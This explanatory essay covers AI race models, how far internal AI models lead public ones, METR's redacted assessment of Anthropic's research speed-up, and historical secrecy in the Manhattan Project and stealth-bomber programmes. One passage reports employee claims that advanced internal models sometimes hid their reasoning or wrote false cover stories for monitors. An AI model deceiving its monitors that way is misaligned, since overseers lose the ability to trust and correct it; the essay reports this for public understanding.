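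Knowing a rival's capability makes disaster less likely when one team is far ahead. If the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, and the stronger team doesn't know how weak its rival is, it takes some risk and the chance of disaster is 10%. If it does know, it can take every precaution and still win easily, so the chance is zero.

On average, knowing the other team's capability does more harm than good in this example, and the difference grows as skill becomes more important. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, which means the other team must be weak too. When they know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are. If µ, the importance of skill, doubles to 4, the chance that both teams fall below a given level drops to a quarter of what it was, but the chance that they are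 close only roughly halves. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is then 8% if teams know only their own capability and 23% if they know both.

Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy between rivals isn't always safer. They found that less hostile teams can sometimes benefit from public knowledge. With µ and e both at 0.5, their formulas give a 78% risk if each team knows only its own capability and a 67% risk if each knows both teams' capabilities.

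### When information lowers the risk

The 2013 model assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption and let luck play a part. If k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores, the first side wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. At m = 0, the race is a coin toss. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives about 95%. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

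In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, cutting corners barely improves a side's chances, so both sides quickly become more careful once they can see each other's capabilities. Public information is therefore safer when luck matters a lot. It also helps when it reveals that one side is far ahead.

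The threshold of 6 is not a general rule, and other values of µ and enmity could move it a long way. With the same values as the example, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% in a fully decisive race for both private and public knowledge, so the example is almost exactly at the point where the two are equally dangerous. In both the earlier and later models, a race is never more dangerous when neither side knows even its own capability than when each side knows its own.

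Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching widely for something that works, and high when a technology improves on an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could know how much a bigger effort would help. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take.

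The frontier AI race looks fairly decisive by that test, because scaling laws let developers partly predict what more compute will achieve. GPT-4.5's disappointing results show that luck still matters. If automated AI research can turn a small lead into a large one, the race will become more decisive just before transformative AI arrives. Telling rivals about capabilities would then be more dangerous than it is now.

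The paper's historical examples illustrate the theory better than they test it. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, long after it knew it was ahead. With the Sputnik satellite, the Soviet Union showed its lead publicly instead of keeping it secret, which prompted the United States to speed up and launch its own satellite four months later.

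### Why Kokotajlo came to favour openness

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for much the same reason as in the 2013 model. He thought news of progress would set off an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks this race is happening anyway and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whatever a developer announces. Since China would probably find out about secret progress, secrecy would mainly keep the American public uninformed.

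In terms of the race models, he is saying that the teams have already given up nearly all the safety they can, so information can't make them any more reckless. Something similar happens in the 2013 model when µ is close to zero, and teams take no precautions regardless of what they know.

At least one leading developer could still become less cautious. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had recently delayed the first stage of training for a new model to improve security. A rival's announcement could make it harder for Anthropic to do this again. Kokotajlo is right that an announcement has less effect if competitors already know roughly where they stand, but he may be wrong to treat the effect as almost nothing.

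Secrecy can also make a race worse. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that the delay between internal use and public release intensifies the AI race unnecessarily. One way this could happen is that rivals who can't see a developer's real capabilities may overestimate them, as the missile race suggests.

Kokotajlo also changed his mind for reasons that neither race model includes. He had assumed that the best protection against a takeover was for well-meaning people to build AGI first, but he now expects even they would be tempted to abuse their power. He also thinks openness could bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to checking the developer's safety arguments and studying its models. In the race models, each team decides how safe to be and outsiders can't help. If outsiders can find a flaw the developer missed, openness can lower the risk of disaster even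 while it speeds up the race.

### Bostrom on openness now and later

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom judges the short-term effects of openness separately from its long-term ones. By openness, he usually means that developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

Bostrom thinks openness is mostly good in the short term. Any number of people can use the same software at little extra cost, so sharing it spreads the benefits. Over a somewhat longer period, a rule that forced companies to share everything might discourage them from paying for research. They would still have some reason to do it, because copying takes time and research keeps their own staff up to date. Sharing also prevents groups from wasting effort on the same problem. Bostrom can't tell whether forced sharing would speed up progress overall, but he thinks a company that chose to share its basic research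 probably would. He expects faster progress to be beneficial at this stage, despite risks such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

The long-term effects depend on two problems with extremely advanced AI. The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

The control problem gets harder if openness leaves competitors close together. A developer whose competitors were only weeks behind would lose its lead if it needed six months to make a finished system safe, or if the safe version ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. But openness also lets outsiders help find mistakes. Bostrom suggests that outsiders may be especially useful for safety, because developers get frequent evidence of whether their AI is capable but can more easily fool themselves about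 whether it is safe.

Politically, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI to itself, but it also spreads power among more developers, who might fail to agree on limits. Bostrom worries most about this if a future technology makes attack much easier than defence.

His overall judgement depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if people alive today matter most, the case for getting the medical benefits of AI sooner is strong. If future generations matter equally, avoiding a permanent catastrophe matters far more than avoiding a few years' delay, and openness about science and code looks worse.

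A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by sharing its work early and becoming secretive near the end of development. The drawback, according to Bostrom, is that if everyone knows a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that others will benefit from the final system, so they have less reason to stop racing. OpenAI's founders said they wanted to keep AI out of the hands of a small group, but the company had largely stopped publishing its methods by the time of GPT-4.

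## How much AI companies hide today

In 2025, the AI Futures Project predicted that the first AGI would stay secret for some months. Anthropic's internal models are already roughly two to three months ahead of its public ones, judging by figures from November and December 2026. Outsiders know much less about the internal models of OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

### The gap at Anthropic

The figures are scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. A single test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. To avoid this, Epoch AI's method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can place models on one scale even if their results come from different tests.

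In November, METR published a chart of scores for Anthropic's public models and several internal ones, dating each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. Brinton compared the best internal score with the best public one for every day from late February to late September 2026, and found an average gap of about five points. The average is 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its Fable model, and 4.5 in another variant of the calculation.

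Because a point on the index has no obvious meaning, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) converts points to time using a trend of 29 points a year. The table applies this conversion to three measurements. The newest is from *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), which notes that a new Anthropic post mentions an internal model with a score of 186.3. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4.

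| Comparison | Gap in points | Time at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two internal models against public models from the same dates | 1.6–1.7 | 3 weeks |
| Average, late February to late September 2026 | about 5 | 9 weeks |
| Best internal model mentioned in early December 2026 | 6.9 | 12 weeks |

The times are how long Anthropic would need, at its recent pace, to get from the public model's score to the internal model's. The true gap may be larger, because a small research team could have a model for weeks before most employees do. At Anthropic's pace before October 2025, which METR estimates was about half as fast, a five-point gain would have taken nearly four months.

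Outsiders who rely on open-weight models are further behind. In early December, the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed model by about three months on a different index. Adding the two gaps suggests that Anthropic's best internal model is very roughly half a year ahead of any model the public can download.

A score doesn't show how much a company uses its model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. That number is a loose guess, but a company can clearly get more out of the same model by running thousands of copies at once.

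### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's chart comes from its November 5 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

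Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In its pilot exercise with four companies early in the year, METR had access to the internal models and their unedited reasoning. The autumn assessment covered only one company but examined that company's research progress in much more depth.

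Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate from the capability index alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choices METR made in its analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. A result of 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making almost three years of progress in one, while a speed-up of 1.1 would hardly matter. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that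 Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published, to 1.9. They also make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos models and then went on at its old pace, which Mowshowitz says someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

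nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and AI was then too weak a programmer to explain the change. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-off improvement a year later. The public data fit this explanation reasonably well. METR had further evidence for its own view, but readers can't judge it because Anthropic removed it from the report.

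### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so most of METR's best evidence is missing. METR says the evidence it could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements from training, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

Anthropic redacted the support for some of METR's most important findings. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are missing. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Anyone planning for transformative AI would want to check that finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

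Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported the company's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (Brinsa quotes both). Readers might not have reached a firm conclusion even if they had seen the evidence, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

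METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. This made the missing evidence what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because readers know roughly what they can't see. A legislator could therefore ask for it.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the team member's work.

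With so much missing, outsiders have tried to test the main finding against the fragments that remain. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, argues that this is consistent with models improving only twice as fast:

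1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Since growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the effect on algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in work. Researchers must therefore be working four to nine times as fast.
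3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last. After several months of faster progress, the required speed-up is higher still, perhaps tenfold.

The match with the polls is weak evidence, because employees voted with emoji and METR treated the results as very loose. Cotra's answer also depends heavily on the assumption that work and compute matter equally, which Anthropic's internal data might have helped to check.

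### Two versions of a risk report

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models from February to July 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also received a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

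The difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold is a twofold speedup. According to Cotra's summary of the company's safety policy, research counts as dramatically accelerated when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's best estimate was below two in both versions, so it didn't contradict itself. The public report also disclosed that the company had become less confident because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests (Benzinga, 2026). But someone who read only the public version would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold.

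Outsiders found out almost twelve weeks later, when METR published its review. That same week, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

Anthropic chose to publish some embarrassing facts in its August report. One was an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier (an automated filter), which the company had failed to notice earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it didn't have to, though he made this conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

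Withholding evidence can also make a true statement unconvincing. In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had surveyed too few employees and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

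### Models the public can't use

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it at first let only a little over 40 organisations use the model, to give defenders a head start on hackers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* stresses that no regulator required this restriction and that another company might not have chosen it.

Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview and why they could not use it, but not immediately. METR's chart appears to show an early version in late February, so most Anthropic employees could probably use it for more than a month before the announcement. During that time, software companies outside the programme did not know that an AI could attack their products so effectively.

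On November 30, Amodei announced in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company can still use these models internally, including for capabilities research after a short wait. The pause may well make the public safer from hackers, but while it lasts it will also widen the gap between the models Anthropic uses and those available to the public.

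Anthropic disclosed both of these decisions itself, but the most alarming claims about unreleased models come from employees who spoke to a reporter anonymously. In the Axios article of November 24, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had come to doubt that the strongest models could be released safely. Her sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

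More than two dozen sources is a lot for such a story, and in the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute that the models exist or are hard to make safe. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. But frightened employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean a small minority of the thousands who work at these companies.

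The claim that internal models are "far more powerful" than public ones is also hard to reconcile with the 6.9-point gap measured for Anthropic's unreleased model. Lifland notes that this is about the same as the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, both of which Anthropic sells. Mills's sources gave no figure and may have had newer models in mind. The index may also not measure what impressed them, since it relies on tasks with clear answers. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may be only a few points ahead of one that can't.

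### What companies publish

Companies disclose most about the models they sell. With each major release, the leading American developers usually publish a system card describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. System cards can also include facts about the company's own research. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before. That card came out about six weeks before METR's assessment, so a careful reader could have known about much of the speed-up before METR reported it.

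However, system cards are hard to compare or check. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly prove or disprove. They publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves well, but a company may have trained the model, perhaps by accident, to do well on those tests in particular.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item of information it publishes about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Companies scored worst on training data, training compute, and what happens to a model after its release. Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, as quoted by Axios, concludes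 that "the most capable models are now the least transparent".

The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates the change. The researchers replaced many of the questions in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. The index also concerns each company's flagship product, so a company could get a high score while using a much stronger model that it had never mentioned.

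Chinese developers tend to hide different things. Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their best-known models, so the American and British governments' testing centres could examine them without asking permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's consent and had to accept its redactions. But weights don't show what data a company trained on, which is one reason the dispute over distillation from American models is hard to settle. They also don't show whether the company has a better unreleased model. Chinese developers have less money to build one and a strong incentive to release their models while they are trying to catch up, so the gap between their internal and public models may be smaller than Anthropic's, though nobody outside those companies appears to have measured it.

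## Secrecy in past weapons programmes

AI companies have had models worth hiding for only a few years, so people who expect secrecy often look for evidence in weapons programmes. They most often cite the Manhattan Project of 1942 to 1945. Its managers hid the atomic bomb from nearly all of Congress and most of the people building it, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

### The scientists who first wanted secrecy

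Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, made the first attempt to keep the bomb secret. In 1933, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a particle called a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, those two could do the same to two more atoms, and so on, until the material released an enormous amount of energy. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Britain's leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

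In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, asked the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about what might follow. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a danger he thought would probably never arise, and Szilard by assuming it was real.

By mid-March 1939, Fermi and Szilard's groups at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction possible. The French published at once. The Americans agreed to hold back their papers, and Szilard's friends telegraphed Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark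 would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Leading British physicists supported the plan, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. His team also needed the credit for its discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. A misleading news report had made it look as if the Americans were already telling the press. In April, the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. German scientists promptly wrote to their government about the estimate, and a British physicist warned his own government.

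Szilard had more success in persuading physicists to withhold results in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group found that carbon was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the result secret. German scientists overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbed, so they rejected it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium.

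In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published an important step towards plutonium without realising its connection with bombs. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and a committee of scientists decided which to withhold. The government took no part. The physicist Henry Smyth's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, calls the arrangement "very successful" and stresses that it was voluntary.

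Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Soviet physicists published a good measurement of carbon in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice. They would probably have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, but it is hard to be sure that keeping the result secret made the difference.

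Szilard's experience gives little reason to hope that AI researchers will agree among themselves to withhold dangerous methods. A single refusal defeated his plan in 1939. Breit's committee succeeded the next year because German troops were overrunning France and American physicists already felt close to war. Szilard also saw that secrecy would harm young scientists' careers, and suggested paying them extra for papers they didn't publish. AI companies already pay their researchers very well, which may be one reason so many accept secrecy.

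### How the money got past Congress

In the autumn of 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed to limit discussion of atomic bomb policy to six people: himself, the vice president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The following March, he told Bush that the Army could take over the work if it made "adequate provision for absolute secrecy" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

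On December 16, 1942, Vannevar Bush wrote to President Roosevelt that the full atomic bomb programme would cost $400 million. The Army had already allotted $85 million from its construction funds. Bush wanted Roosevelt to ask Congress in the spring for the other $315 million, as money the president could spend at his discretion. He wrote that having to defend the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy".

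Bush saw Germany as the enemy, but he also feared that the committee's members would never accept that the bomb was more than science fiction, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011). Secrecy therefore protected the project from legislators as well as from German spies. Wellerstein thinks the legislators might well have judged the bomb a bad investment, since it was a huge gamble.

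By 1944, the project needed more money than the government could quietly take from other budgets. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, went to the leaders of the House of Representatives for the money. Stimson brought Bush and General George Marshall, whom Congress greatly admired, and asked the leaders to hide the money in a military spending bill and discourage questions about it. He made the same request to a few senators. An hour before the meeting, one senator got a phone call instructing him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

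Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", though only seven or eight members knew what it was for. Edmondson read the debates on the bill in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about the item. One of the informed congressmen told a reporter. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, saw them talking and told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter never did.

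Even the few who knew of the plan could hardly judge it. Senator Elmer Thomas later wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting. He had no staff or outside scientist to consult, so he had to rely on the people asking for the money to explain the project.

Other members of Congress noticed that something was missing. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into military waste, asked about the project, and Stimson asked him to trust the War Department. Truman still learned roughly what it was for and told a constituent, so Bush had some reason to fear leaks. Representative Albert Engel, a Republican who paid for his own inspections of military sites, couldn't get into the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He threatened to raise the matter on the House floor, and officials eventually let him and a few colleagues visit. Truman became vice president in January 1945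 but received a full explanation of the bomb only after Roosevelt's death in April made him president.

### 125,000 workers and a fivefold overrun

At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans. Because turnover was high, about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, according to Ord. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that the vast majority of them didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

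The project's managers achieved this through compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their own task required. It worked so well because most jobs required little understanding of the whole project. About two thirds of the labour went into construction. The plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford in Washington State received 80% of the money, while the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb, received only 4%. A machine operator at Oak Ridge could spend a shift keeping a needle on a dial in the right range without knowing that the machine separated one kind of uranium from another.

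The final cost was about $2 billion, five times the estimate Bush had given Roosevelt. Wellerstein argues that secrecy masked the overrun, because the project could draw more money as the work got harder. But he points out that American defence projects still sometimes cost several times their first estimates, even with Congress watching. Secrecy may not have made the bomb more expensive, but it gave Congress no opportunity to ask whether the bomb was still worth building at five times the price.

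The project was also a small part of American war spending. Ord estimates that it had cost $1.83 billion by August 1945, about 0.6% of the $296 billion total. A few hundred million dollars for "expediting production" did not stand out in a budget of that size.

### From deterring Germany to bombing Japan

The United States started building the bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first. Bush told Roosevelt in his letter of December 1942 that Germany was quite possibly ahead. But Hitler had decided against a large bomb programme that June, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). His advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

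The Americans spent most of the war racing to build the bomb before Germany, not knowing that Germany had dropped out. German secrecy was only part of the reason. The United States and Britain also did little spying on the German programme, which Ord finds surprising because fear of that programme was a key reason for their own.

As the work progressed, the people in charge came to assume they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and they began planning to use it against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme. Wellerstein calls this mission creep and argues that secrecy hid it. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy on the bomb, so hardly anyone could say that the original reason for building it had disappeared.

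Some of the scientists tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, a group at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning, and predicted an arms race if it did. In July, Szilard organised a petition asking that the United States use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender, and that Truman make the decision personally. About 70 scientists signed. Szilard had been among the first to want secrecy, but it prevented him from appealing to the public. Neither effort changed the plan, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

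A public debate might not have prevented the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since 85% of Americans approved of them in an August 1945 Gallup poll. The stronger case against secrecy concerns its effect on postwar planning. A small committee began to consider postwar problems only in May 1945, and it spent much of its effort on publicity and a draft law that Congress quickly rejected. According to Wellerstein, the United States came out of the war with no coherent policy on atomic energy. Officials believed there was a single atomic "secret" that they could keep for a long time.

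### What the Soviet Union knew

The Manhattan Project's security staff investigated more than 1,500 leaks of secret information and handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. These figures come from the project's internal history, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists article *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most leaks were careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the American South gave sermons comparing the power of God with the energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

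The investigators missed the serious leaks. The Soviet Union had several sources inside Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs, who gave it detailed accounts of the bomb's design, and Theodore Hall, who independently confirmed them. Yet *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the internal history, written in 1944, according to which prompt action had stopped spies from passing on "any substantial amount" of information.

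Spies told Soviet scientists in 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. They also reported that the Americans were working on reactors that ran on natural uranium, which Soviet physicists had thought impossible. The physicists soon worked out how to arrange the fuel so that such a reactor would run. In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

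The US government revealed one detail of its bomb programme by trying to hide it. In August 1945, it published the Smyth Report to show what scientists could now discuss publicly. Anything the report left out was still secret. The first version mentioned that certain fission products can build up in a reactor and stop it. Officials removed that sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realised the problem was important.

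Germany and Japan never discovered the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein doubts that American security deserves much credit, since both countries had very weak spy networks in the United States and overlooked several prominent leaks. He concludes that secrecy kept Congress and the public out of the discussion but did not keep Stalin from learning about the project.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

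After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy and how much information about it should stay secret. It rejected a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role. Many Manhattan Project scientists had campaigned against that bill, arguing that there was no lasting secret to keep. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, gave control to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. But it also imposed stricter secrecy rules than the country had ever had in peacetime.

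Information usually becomes secret when an official classifies it. Under the Act, however, "restricted data" was secret from the moment it came into existence, and stayed secret unless the Commission released it. This category covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of their explosive material and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The rule applies even if the information comes from a private citizen who has never worked for the government.

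Officials tested the rule in 1979, when the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A court stopped publication, but the government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's ideas secret. A similar law for AI would raise the same question about research that companies paid for themselves.

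The Act also gave Congress the access it had lacked during the war. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Unlike the few legislators Stimson approached in 1944, its members had a legal right to information and a staff to help them understand it.

Wartime secrecy led Congress into a mistake when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act cut off nearly all sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt had promised Britain in a secret agreement that cooperation would continue after the war, but the legislators who wrote the Act didn't know about it. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, later told Winston Churchill that the law would have been different if they had.

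The committee's part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb shows the strengths and limits of this kind of oversight. After the Soviet test of 1949, the government debated in secret whether to develop a bomb that could be a thousand times more powerful. The Commission's scientific advisers opposed it. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, pressed Truman to go ahead. Elected representatives therefore took part in the decision, as they had not in 1945. But the public learned of the debate only because a committee member let it slip on television in November, and Truman ordered the work to continue less than three months later.

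McMahon's enthusiasm was typical of the committee, which usually wanted more reactors and weapons than the Commission did. Critics came to see it as the industry's champion, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Edmondson notes that members of today's national security committees also tend to be hawkish. A small group with access to secrets may therefore be well informed but fail to ask the questions a sceptical public would.

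### The stealth bomber and special access programmes

*What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes a similar peacetime struggle over the secrecy of the B-2, an American bomber that radar can barely detect. Much of the science behind it was public. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published a theory of how edges scatter radar waves, and American engineers read it in translation. Early work by the company Northrop to apply the theory to aircraft was unclassified. But from 1977, according to Collier, the Pentagon treated stealth as one of its most important secrets.

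The Pentagon ran the B-2 as a special access programme, so even people with a top secret clearance could see information about it only if officials had approved them for the programme. Under Pentagon rules, research was normally supposed to stay unclassified unless it produced an unusually significant breakthrough that other countries didn't know about, and officials decided that stealth met this standard.

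At first, only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes. In 1980, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, revealed that the United States was developing stealth aircraft. This turned a deep secret into a shallow one, in Pozen's terms, and legislators could now ask about the details, particularly the cost. Senator John Glenn warned Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, that hiding the cost was weakening support for the stealth bomber. In 1986, the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Weinberger that some secrecy was necessary but that he should release the most basic figures, and he released a few of them.

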